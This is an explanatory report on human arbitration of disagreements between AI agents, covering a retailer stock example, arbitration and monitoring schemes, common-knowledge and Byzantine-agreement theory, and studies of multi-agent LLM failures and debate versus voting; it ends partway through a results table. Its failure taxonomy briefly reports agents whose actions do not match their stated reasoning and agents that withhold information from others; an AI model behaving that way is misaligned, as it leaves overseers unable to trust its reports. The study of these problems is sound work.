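# Human arbitration of disagreements between AI agents: how it is done and whether it scales

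## What it means for a human to settle a disagreement between AI agents

In human arbitration, a person decides between conflicting claims or plans from two or more AI agents, and the agents then act on that decision. The need arises when an organisation gives linked tasks to several agents. For example, one buys stock, another sells it and a third answers customers, each working from its own instructions and documents. Eventually, two of them reach incompatible conclusions. Software can settle some of these cases by rule. Others need someone to look something up, say what a word means or decide which agent's objective comes first, and one option is to refer those cases to a person.

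### Agents, records and a retailer with 400 units or none

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools or messages. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes a generative system, which produces content when someone prompts it, from an agent, which takes actions towards a goal and adapts as circumstances change. The agents discussed here reason with a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. The software around the model, called scaffolding, performs tasks such as collecting observations (a screenshot, for instance) and feeding them back to the model, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes. An agent's context is the instructions, records and messages available to it when it decides. The model has no other source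 of information about current facts, such as today's stock or this morning's emails.

An imaginary retailer runs a purchasing agent and a sales agent, and a customer asks whether a product is in stock. The purchasing agent reports 400 units available because its context contains a delivery note for 400, while the sales agent reports none because its context contains the morning's warehouse count of zero. The goods are on the loading dock, awaiting inspection. Both agents reported their records correctly, but nobody had told either of them whether delivered goods count as "available" before they pass inspection.

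Two or more agents disagree when they hold claims or plans that cannot all be accepted or carried out. The retailer can give the customer only one answer, so 400 and zero cannot both stand, even though neither agent has made a mistake. Ground truth is the fact, or the record accepted as authoritative, against which someone can check a claim. The retailer has ground truth about the boxes, since anyone can walk to the dock and count them, but it has none about the word "available" until a person with the authority to define it writes a definition down. That definition would naturally go in a shared record, which is a store of facts and decisions that all the agents concerned read and treat as authoritative. The retailer has a delivery note and a count sheet but no shared record.

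### Five kinds of disagreement

Researchers sort conflicts between agents in several ways. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) list misaligned goals, competition for resources, partial information, fragmented authority and bad timing as recurring causes. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) separates subjective differences, such as interpretations and ethical values, from objective ones, such as unequal knowledge. The person who has to settle a conflict will find it more useful to ask what would end it, and small changes to the retailer's situation give five different answers.

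Suppose the delivery note lists 400 units and a third agent, working from the dock camera, reports 380. This disagreement is about a checkable fact, so a careful count settles it. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (2019), which studies conflicts between two agents in road traffic, calls such conflicts "observation-resolvable". Each agent chooses based on local beliefs that are consistent with several states of the world, and further information can resolve the conflict by ruling some of those states out. A human contributes by finding the fact, but a sensor or a database query could often find it too. A person therefore probably adds least in these cases, except when only a person can reach the evidence.

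In the retailer's original case, the agents disagree about what "available" means. Counting the boxes again would not settle this, because both agents could accept that 400 boxes are on the dock and still give different answers. Copying each agent's document into the other's context may not help either, because, as *Stop Reducing Responsibility* notes, agents can reach contradictory conclusions even when they start from identical information. A stock manager who knows why the company inspects deliveries can supply the missing definition by ruling that "available" means "passed inspection", which makes the answer to the customer zero. If the ruling reaches the agents, it also covers every later delivery, so a few minutes of one person's time can remove a whole class of disagreements.

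Suppose the inspection finishes at noon and all 400 units pass. The sales agent is still using the morning's count of zero, which was correct under the manager's definition at eight o'clock but is now wrong. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem inside a single agent, whose memory contains an old server address while its file of standing procedures requires a new one. The paper's taxonomy contrasts "stale or customized" historical data with updated, standardised data. An older entry may be a leftover, or it may be a customized exception that someone made on purpose, and always using the newest record would discard both. A human can find out which record is current and whether anyone meant to keep the old one.

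In a fourth variation, everyone agrees that 400 units are available, but the sales agent has a wholesale order for 300 and a second agent, which runs the web shop, is reserving 250, so the two plans compete for limited stock. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) examines a spatial version, in which agents request the same cell or an object of limited capacity, and each request is valid alone but they can't all be granted. Software can commit requests in the order in which responses arrive, but that order can then change who gets access even though no agent's intention has changed. It can instead reject every conflicting request, which makes order irrelevant but may also stop useful activity. Either rule determines how the goods are allocated, and its author may not have considered wholesale customers. A human can set a priority, split the stock, or discover that another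 delivery is due on Thursday and both plans can go ahead.

In the last variation, the agents' goals come from different people. The finance manager has told the purchasing agent to keep stock low, and the sales director has told the sales agent never to run out. The agents agree on the count, the definition and the date, but the purchasing agent plans to cancel the next order and the sales agent plans to place it. *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments* (2014), a paper on rooms and buildings with computing built into them, uses "goal conflict" only for agents that are part of the same situation and have compatible models of the world but conflicting goals. Checking that the models are compatible is useful in practice, because an apparent clash of goals sometimes disappears once both agents have the same facts.

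Poudel and colleagues built a clear example of a conflict that more information would not resolve. They gave two agents, both running on the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the same diesel generators and batteries on a simulated power grid. One agent had to minimise cost and the other had to preserve reserves. In the hour the researchers chose for the test, the cost agent's ideal plan ran the generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharged the batteries at 0.3375 megawatts. The resilience agent's ideal plan left the generators off and charged the batteries at the same rate. Someone has to choose between the goals or decide how much of one to give up for the other. For the retailer, that person needs authority over both finance and sales, not just knowledge of the warehouse.

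Real disputes aren't labeled by type. A manager who mistakes the dispute over what "available" means for a dispute about a fact will send someone to count boxes, get an accurate number, and face the same dispute again when the next delivery arrives.

### Arbitration and its neighbours

In arbitration, a third party decides a disagreement and the decision binds the agents. The term comes from the settlement of disputes between people and companies. The World Intellectual Property Organization defines arbitration as a procedure in which the parties agree to submit a dispute to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision. Once the parties have agreed, none can withdraw on its own. With AI agents, the company that runs them, rather than the agents themselves, decides that a human arbiter's ruling will be binding, and it has to build a way to put the ruling into effect.

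Mediation leaves the decision with the disagreeing parties. In its notes on mediation, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) explains that a mediator helps the parties communicate but cannot impose a solution. It adds that many jurisdictions bar a mediator from later arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree. The retailer's stock manager faces no such restrictions. She can ask the two agents to compare records and agree on a figure, and rule if they fail. She can also have them argue their cases to her before she rules, a procedure known as debate. This is still arbitration as long as she makes the decision.

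The power-grid experiment shows the difference, although no person took part in it. In one arrangement, a mediator agent collected the two agents' proposals and returned compromises. In another, a fixed formula replaced the mediator and computed a weighted average of the proposals. An agent counted double if its current proposal was half as far from the previous average as its opening proposal had been. In the one trial of each arrangement that Poudel and colleagues trace in detail, the mediated agents reached consensus after nine rounds, while two agents negotiating directly, with no third party, needed five. Under the formula, ten rounds passed without agreement because the resilience agent's proposals stayed on the charging side, and the program then imposed its last average as the default. An imposed default binds the agents as an arbiter's ruling would, but nobody had judged whether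 reserves mattered more than cost at that hour. The formula rewarded flexibility instead. The choice of method seems to have mattered little to the result, since the average outcomes of the three arrangements over 20 trials were similar. But agents trading megawatts can compromise on an amount, whereas a dispute over two meanings of "available" has no useful compromise.

Many organisations already have people approve agents' actions, but this can miss disagreements between agents. The Government of Canada's guide recommends a review step whenever an agent's action changes the state of a system, by sending, publishing, spending or updating a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. The approver looks at one proposed action and answers yes or no. At the retailer, an approver could confirm the purchasing agent's update of the stock page to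 400 units at ten o'clock and the sales agent's email turning a customer away at eleven. Because the screen shows one action at a time, the approver could find each reasonable and miss the contradiction between them.

Monitoring also misses the disagreement, because a person who monitors agents looks for behaviour outside the expected range. In the Canadian guide's example, an agent that should only draft replies to service requests begins closing the requests during a surge, and a good monitoring system pauses it and alerts the team. Neither of the retailer's agents has overstepped, so an alarm that responds to misconduct by one agent would not go off. The company would need a separate check that compares what different agents claim.

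### Waiting for a person, or watching over the agents

The Australian government's *Key terms* for agentic AI defines human-in-the-loop systems as those in which a human reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. A human-on-the-loop system operates autonomously while a human monitors it as a whole and intervenes when needed. A human-out-of-the-loop system makes decisions without any human interaction. In practice, a human-in-the-loop system waits for the person to respond before acting, while a human-on-the-loop system goes ahead and the person may stop or reverse the action.

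A person can settle a disagreement before or after the agents act. The retailer can hold the customer's enquiry until the stock manager has ruled, which delays the answer. Or it can let the agents proceed on a provisional rule, such as using the lower figure, and allow the manager to overturn it later. Any harm done in the meantime may be trivial, as with a wrong figure on a web page, or irreversible, as with a customer who has gone elsewhere. The Canadian guide illustrates rising autonomy with a scheduling assistant. At the second level, the assistant drafts an invitation and waits for approval. At the fourth, it reschedules meetings by itself within set limits and escalates the exceptions, meaning it passes them to a person or to a higher level of authority. Most schemes for human arbitration need something like that fourth level, with agents running freely until a disagreement meets some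 condition for stopping.

The idea of one person overseeing machines that largely run themselves is much older than language models. In the 1960s, engineers who operated remote arms and vehicles struggled with the delay between a command and its visible effect. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* (Sheridan) recounts how Ferrell and Sheridan showed in 1967 that an operator could get around the delay by supervising the remote machine instead of steering it. *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976) applied the same scheme to aircraft, nuclear and chemical plants and industrial robots, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied it under water. By the time of the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (edited by Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), supervisory control had a settled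 definition: one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, receive information from it and adjust it now and then, while the computer itself controls the process through its own sensors and effectors. The report warned that such systems reduce manual work but depend on human decisions and are vulnerable to errors in them. *Automation* (Sheridan) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience; arbitration belongs mostly to diagnosing and intervening. The telerobotics work also observed that many robots can be supervised from one command station, and the number that one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance was later called fan-out. Language-model agents fit this history, except that the supervisor of a chemical plant watches a physical process through instruments, whereas the supervisor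 of the retailer's agents mostly reads text that the agents themselves have written about orders, messages and records.

### Three tests of a decision

How well human arbitration works depends on whether the decision is right, whether it arrives in time, and whether the agents follow it.

What makes a decision right depends on the kind of disagreement. A decision about a fact is right if it matches ground truth, and a decision about stale information is right if it picks the record that now holds. A definition can be judged by whether it serves the company's purpose in using the word (the retailer presumably inspects goods so that customers do not receive broken ones) and whether the person who set it had the authority to do so, but there is no fact to check it against. A choice between goals or between rival claims on scarce stock can be judged in the same way, and also by whether the person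 knew what they would give up under each option. Accuracy is therefore easy to measure for some disagreements and hard for others, and experiments tend to use the easy ones.

How quickly a person must rule depends on the action at stake. A ruling on "available" that takes three hours is fast enough for next week's purchasing plan but too late for a customer who wanted an answer within ten minutes. The delay includes both the time the case waits in the queue and the time the person spends on it, so someone who decides quickly can still rule too late if the queue is long.

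Agents follow a decision when their later actions conform to it, and an agent's acknowledgement is only weak evidence that they will. The purchasing agent may reply that it understands the new definition, then start a new session the next morning with only the delivery notes in its context and report stock from the dock again.

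## Why agents without shared facts cannot always settle it themselves

Two agents that disagree can usually exchange messages, so one remedy is to let them talk until they agree. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and economists have worked out when such talk must lead to agreement, when it can't, and when it does so without making anyone better informed. Their results concern idealised participants, such as processors that follow a protocol exactly or people who update probabilities without error. Language models fit neither description, but the results identify the conditions under which conversation could replace a shared record or an arbiter.

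### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses analyse a puzzle they credit to Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978). Two generals camp on separate hills above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if he attacks alone. They made no plan beforehand, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. A messenger needs an hour to cross between the camps and may get lost or be captured, but on this night he gets through every time.

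General A sends B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and B receives it. A can't attack yet, because he doesn't know that the message arrived and he knows that B will stay in camp if it didn't. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which reaches A. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows that A will hold back if it didn't. A must now acknowledge the acknowledgement, and he is again unsure whether his message arrived.

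Longer exchanges don't help, and Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack. If none arrives, B has never heard of the plan, so the generals can't attack together. Now assume that k messages are never enough, and suppose a protocol works with k + 1. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the protocol guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack too, even if the last message never reaches him. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore no finite number of messages is enough, and neither general ever attacks, even if every message arrives.

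The generals lack common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Halpern and Moses's analysis, each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels, but a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires all of them. They also prove more generally that where communication is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. No messenger can therefore give the generals common knowledge of a plan, although two generals who can see the same clock have common knowledge of the time.

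The proof relies on two assumptions about the channel. At any moment, it must be possible that no further message will ever arrive, and a participant who hears nothing must consider it possible that none of his own messages got through. The conclusion still holds if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay. In that case, according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, nobody can ever have common knowledge that a message has arrived. A known limit on the delay isn't enough either. If a message takes either no time or exactly one second, each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another second, so the participants never reach common knowledge. They can reach it if the delay is always exactly one second, or if the sender stamps the message with the time on a clock that both participants share.

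Engineers nevertheless run distributed computer systems every day. Halpern and Moses explain that this is possible because most tasks don't need guaranteed simultaneity. If it is enough for everyone to act within a few seconds of each other, a weaker form of common knowledge suffices, and a broadcast with bounded delay can produce it. Generals with an unreliable messenger can also adopt a protocol under which, if one attacks, the other very probably will, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through. But no protocol can guarantee that the other will attack, even eventually. So the result does not rule out useful coordination between two software agents, but no number of replies such as "I have understood" makes both sides certain, and whoever relies on them accepts some risk that one agent will act alone.

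Shared memory avoids the problem. Halpern and Moses consider processors that all read a common memory and know only what it contains. Anything one processor knows is then common knowledge, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. A shared record gives agents something close to this, provided they consult it before they act.

### Why rational people cannot agree to disagree

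Each general has trouble knowing what the other knows. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered people who don't have this trouble. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before receiving any private information, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, the posteriors must be equal, no matter how much their private information differs.

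The model lists possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true. Each person's information divides the list into groups called cells, and this division is called a partition. The person can tell which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish the states within it.

Suppose there are nine equally likely states. A's partition is {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9}, and B's is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9}. Each knows the other's partition. The event in question is {3,4} and the true state is 1, so the event has not happened, but neither A nor B can tell. A knows the state is 1, 2 or 3, one of which belongs to the event, so A gives the event probability 1/3. B knows the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, two of which belong to the event, so B gives it probability 1/2. They now take turns announcing their estimates.

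| Announcement | States that everyone can still consider possible | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A: 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B: 1/2 | 1 to 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A: 1/3 again | 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A's first estimate of 1/3 rules out states 7, 8 and 9, where A would have said 0. B already knew that, so B keeps its estimate of 1/2. That estimate rules out states 5 and 6, where B would have said 0, but A already knew that too. If the true state had been 4, A would have started with the cell {4,5,6}, and B's announcement would have left only 4. A would then have been certain of the event and said 1. When A repeats 1/3 instead, B can rule out state 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3, and B changes its estimate to 1/3. B learned something new from the repeated estimate because A had heard B's estimate in between.

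Aumann's proof that such a process can't stop at two different numbers uses the smallest set of states, C, that contains the true state and consists both of whole A-cells and of whole B-cells. Anything that is common knowledge must hold throughout C. If it is common knowledge that A's estimate is q, then A would give the event probability q in every A-cell in C, so the event's probability within C is also q. The same reasoning with B's cells shows that this probability equals B's estimate, so the two estimates must be equal. Before anyone speaks in the example, overlapping cells link all nine states, so C contains all of them. A's estimate is not yet common knowledge, because it would be 0 in states 7 to 9. By the end, C has shrunk to {1,2,3}.

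Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, w, x, y and z. A can tell {w,x} from {y,z}, and B can tell {w,x,y} from {z}. Both estimate the probability of the event {w,z}, and the true state is w. A's estimate is 1/2 and B's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate without being told. But B can't rule out y, and in y A would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1. Their estimates can therefore stay different. If B announces "1/3" and A then announces "1/2", the first announcement rules out z and the second rules out y, so B moves to 1/2.

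Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982, and restate in *Rational dialogues* (2023), that exchanges of this kind always end in agreement. With finitely many states, the announcements must eventually stop ruling any out. Both estimates are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal. The estimates need not move steadily closer along the way. For almost any two equally long lists of estimates that end on the same number, some arrangement of states and partitions would lead two rational people to announce exactly those lists. Someone who reads only the numbers therefore can't easily tell whether the participants are reasoning well.

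How far this applies to real agents depends mostly on the assumption that they share a common prior. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also concedes that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that matching priors may not be enough, because the usual justification supports only the claim that rational agents update on a common prior, not that they know what it is. Geanakoplos (1989) showed that the theorem still holds for agents who make reasoning errors if and only if those errors are "nondeluded" (the agents never rule out the true state) and satisfy a further technical condition called balance.

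The theorem does not guarantee that two agents running on the same language model will converge, even though they may appear to share a prior. The agents work from different instructions, nobody has written the prior down, and the probabilities a model outputs may not come from updating. The theorem is more useful for working out why two agents have failed to converge.

### The same number from different evidence

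Agents can also agree immediately without learning anything from each other. Suppose A sees one fair coin, B sees another, and the question is whether the two coins match. Whichever side each agent sees, it puts the probability of a match at 1/2, so their estimates agree and neither has a reason to revise. All of Aumann's conditions hold. Yet together they have enough information to answer with certainty, and they could do so if either told the other which side its coin showed.

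Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. No single member of the group knows the answer, but someone who knew everything that each member knows would. Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, worked out when people with a common prior can have common knowledge that their estimates are equal. It must be possible for them to have common knowledge that none of them can tell whether the event occurred, and to still have it after learning exactly which set of states makes this so. The coin watchers meet that condition from the start. They agree because neither knows the answer, and each knows that the other doesn't either. A program that compared only the agents' answers would find no conflict to report.

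It can also be unclear how much evidence an estimate is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people predict the next toss of a coin whose bias they don't know, and both start by considering every possible bias equally likely. Each has seen one earlier toss. The person who saw heads gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the person who saw tails gives it 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But if each may have seen several tosses and doesn't know how many the other saw, an estimate of 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads and one tail. Each may then reasonably give more weight to what they saw themselves. Aumann's result still implies that repeated exchanges will end in agreement, but only if both people calculate correctly from a shared prior on how many tosses each might have seen.

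In this example, the participants could avoid all that calculation by listing their tosses. Agents can likewise send the underlying record whenever it is short enough, so that the recipient can check the conclusion instead of guessing what it is based on. But sending everything has drawbacks, and an agent may not know which part of its context the other one lacks.

### When some participants are faulty

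*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) drops the assumption, made so far, that all participants are honest and competent. Unlike in Gray's problem, messages always arrive. The recipient always knows who sent them, and everyone can detect a missing one. But some of the generals may be traitors, who can send anything to anyone. The traitors represent computer components that malfunction in arbitrary ways, including by giving different answers to different parts of the system. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the one he sent.

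Three generals can't guarantee agreement on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. Since he can't tell which case he is in, he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

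Because three generals cannot cope with one traitor, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If a protocol let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three real generals could run it by each simulating f of the 3f. A single traitor among the three would control at most f simulated generals, so the protocol would still work. The three real generals could then cope with one traitor, which contradicts the earlier result.

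Four generals can reach agreement when one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three values he now has, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, the traitor is a lieutenant, and each loyal lieutenant has at least two correct copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. Two traitors require seven generals and three require ten, and the number of messages rises steeply.

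Those thresholds apply to unsigned messages, whose contents the sender controls completely. Lamport and colleagues show that the threshold disappears if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection. The lieutenants can then show each other their signed orders, and two conflicting orders signed by the commander expose him. A company that runs its own agents could get much of this protection from a log that the agents can't edit. It would still need time limits, because a recipient can tell that a message is missing only if it knows how long messages can take and the participants' clocks roughly agree. If delays have no limit, any deterministic protocol may run forever when even one participant is faulty.

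None of these protocols checks whether the order was a good one. Lamport and colleagues note that if several processors depend on one faulty radar, a solution ensures that the sound processors all use the same reading, but that reading may be meaningless. They recommend several radars and a procedure that makes the processors use the redundant data in the same way. Their case for majority voting also assumes that all sound processors produce the same output from the same input, which language-model agents don't reliably do. Agents that run on the same model may also misread a document in the same way. If they do, they all count as faulty under the theory, and f would exceed any limit the designer had assumed. The vote would then produce false consensus, meaning agreement on a wrong answer, with no dissenting agent to alert anyone.

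### Common ground, and beliefs nobody can inspect

People coordinate well enough without an infinite series of messages. Drawing on psychological work by Clark and Marshall, Halpern and Moses describe two ways a group can come to treat something as common knowledge. One is membership of a community. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means and expect each other to know. The other is copresence, when everyone witnesses an event together.

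Halpern and Moses illustrate copresence with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. He asks again, and now both say yes. Alice reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have answered yes the first time. Bob reasons the same way about her. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out, because neither would have known that the other had been told. Similarly, if a company writes the same definition separately into each agent's instructions, every agent has the definition, but none has reason to expect the others to apply it.

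*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a more modest standard for ordinary conversation. Speakers and listeners look for evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a relevant reply, until they believe the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. How much effort this takes depends on the medium. People in the same room can point at things and notice a puzzled face, while people who write to each other lose those cues but can reread what they wrote. The theory is about people, who usually retain some understanding after giving a relevant reply. An agent's reply is weaker evidence, because the agent may not carry the conversation into its next session.

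In the 1990s, software designers tried to remove this kind of uncertainty by giving agents formal languages that defined the meaning of each type of message. An influential standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) based these definitions on the private states of the agents involved. Roughly, an agent could properly "inform" another of a fact only if it believed the fact and did not think the other already had a view about it.

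Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, and Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody outside an agent could check whether it was following such a rule. An observer can record an agent's messages but not its beliefs. Even someone with the program's code would need an agreed way to decide which internal states count as beliefs, and programs by different developers may have no state that obviously qualifies. Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. Under this definition, an agent that informs another of a fact commits itself to that claim, and anyone with the log can check whether it later contradicts itself. This approach does not establish whether the agent is sincere, but an arbiter who sees only messages and records could not establish that anyway.

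Today's language-model agents mostly write in ordinary prose, so they often have no formal rule to break, but the objection applies to them at least as strongly. If the retailer's purchasing agent writes that it believes 400 units are available, nobody can inspect that belief, but someone could open the delivery note if the agent wrote that the note lists 400.

### What a lasting disagreement reveals

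If two agents have repeatedly told each other their estimates and still disagree, either they stopped too soon or at least one of the conditions of Aumann's theorem has failed. Whether an outside arbiter can help depends on which condition failed.

Unshared evidence is the easiest cause to fix. The agents may have exchanged conclusions when they should have exchanged records, or run out of time before finishing the exchange. An arbiter who can see both contexts may not need to rule, since passing a document from one agent to the other can be enough. As the coin example shows, this remedy doesn't help when agents with complementary evidence happen to give the same answer, because no one would think to call an arbiter without a disagreement.

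The theorem also requires both estimates to concern the same event. If two agents use one word for different sets of states, as the retailer's agents did with "available", they are estimating different events. An arbiter can fix this by ruling on the definition, as long as every agent learns of the ruling and learns that the others know it too.

Different priors are harder to deal with. They are the likely explanation when agents with the same records and definitions reason without obvious error and still disagree, for instance about whether a supplier will deliver on time. Aumann observed that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not when the differences in priors are "innate". An arbiter may be able to find new evidence, such as the supplier's record over the past year, that makes the priors matter less. Otherwise she can only choose which estimate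 the organisation will act on, which ends the dispute but doesn't make either estimate more accurate. The theorem doesn't cover conflicts between goals, which can persist even when the agents agree on every probability.

If one of the agents is faulty, an arbiter needs more than authority. She also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' own accounts, such as a signed log or a count of the boxes. When one agent says it sent a figure and another says it received a different one, she is in the position of Lieutenant 1, who gets the same messages whichever of the other two is lying. Independent evidence lets her identify the faulty agent and take it out of service. Otherwise she has to guess, and if the agents obey her, a wrong guess will leave all of them using the same wrong figure.

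## What goes wrong when language-model agents talk without a shared record

The theorems about messages and estimates assume idealised participants, so we have to observe conversations between language models to learn how they fail.

### How often the trouble lies between the agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) counted what goes wrong when several language-model agents share a task. According to the paper's conference version, they first worked with expert human annotators to closely analyse 150 traces (logs of everything the agents wrote and did) and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then applied the list to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent systems, with a language model doing much of the labelling.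 The agents ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* attributes about 44% of the failures it examines to flaws in system design, such as agents that repeat finished steps or fail to stop when they should. Missing or faulty checks on the result account for about 24%. The remaining 32% come from misalignment between agents, which here means poor coordination, not bad intentions. A summary of an earlier version of the paper puts the share from misalignment at 37%.

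Better conversation could not fix all of that 32%. The largest share, 13.2 percentage points, comes from agents whose actions don't match their stated reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. Another 7.4 points come from agents drifting off the task. Another message or a shared record might have prevented the rest: agents that didn't ask for clarification (6.8 points), lost their place when a conversation restarted (2.2), ignored what another agent told them (1.9) or withheld information the others needed (0.85). In one trace, an agent that handled phone functions didn't tell its supervising agent what kind of username a login required. The supervisor didn't ask, and the task failed after repeated login attempts.

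That last group is probably too small, because some communication failures leave nothing to label. A reader can mark information as withheld only if the log shows that an agent had it and that it mattered. If two agents use a word in different senses and finish the task without noticing, no single entry in the log looks wrong.

Later work extends the taxonomy but doesn't update the percentages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a new taxonomy from conversations of several rounds that ended in a wrong answer. It allows several labels per conversation because causes often interact, but it gives little information about how often conversations go wrong. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark of how well agents track what other agents know, attributes failures more to coordination than to the ability of the underlying models. According to the paper, agents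 often fail to combine information spread among them even when their messages get through.

### Most of the gain comes from voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether talking helps agents correct each other, using questions with known answers. Five copies of one model each answered a question independently, then read other copies' answers and answered again, for two, three or five rounds. The most common final answer won. The paper compared this with a vote on the first answers, without any debate. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, everyday reasoning and judgements about which of two replies people would prefer.

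With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single agent averaged 72% across the benchmarks, the best of nine debate arrangements averaged 74%, and a plain vote averaged 77%. Six of the nine debate arrangements did worse than the single agent. With Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 62%, 70% and 72%. Debate lowered accuracy most in arithmetic. Voting raised Qwen's accuracy there from 81% to 99%, but accuracy was only 67% after three rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers. Debate beat voting on a few benchmarks, including by up to three points on one set of commonsense questions. Choi and colleagues report that voting still accounted for most of the gain with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model.

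They explain this with a model in which each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks answers in proportion to the weights. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the only wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It reads five answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time it appears. If all five agents started with the same weights, three of the five answers will be right on average, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the agent is still right 60% of the time. In a particular debate it may see four right answers and rise to 70%, or see only one and fall to 40%, but these changes cancel out on average. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

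Voting does better under the same assumptions. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Adding more agents raises that figure, as long as the right answer is each agent's most likely answer.

The model counts replies but leaves out the reasons in them. That may be fair for identical agents discussing an exam question, since they have all seen the same things. It fits the retailer less well. If the purchasing agent learns from another agent that the delivery hasn't passed inspection, it has gained a fact, and the proof gives no reason to expect its accuracy to stay the same. Voting can't help agents like the two coin watchers, who agree on one half even though what they know together gives the complete answer. The case for replacing debate with a vote is therefore strong when every agent sees the same material, but much weaker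 when each has its own records.

### How a debate loses the right answer

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) examined such debates more closely. They gave a team of ten copies of one small model the same problem and ran three rounds. From the second round on, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, with the most confident agent first. A comparison team of ten agents revised their own answers over three rounds without seeing anyone else's. Each team submitted its most common answer.

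The problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult subjects in the multiple-choice exam MMLU, such as college physics and formal logic. The Qwen run on GSM-Hard used 1,017 problems, and the other five pairings of model and test used 100 each. Agreement in the table is the share of the ten agents that gave the team's most common answer, averaged over problems.

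| Test and model | One agent correct | Ten alone: correct | Ten debating: correct | Ten alone: agreement | Ten debating: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
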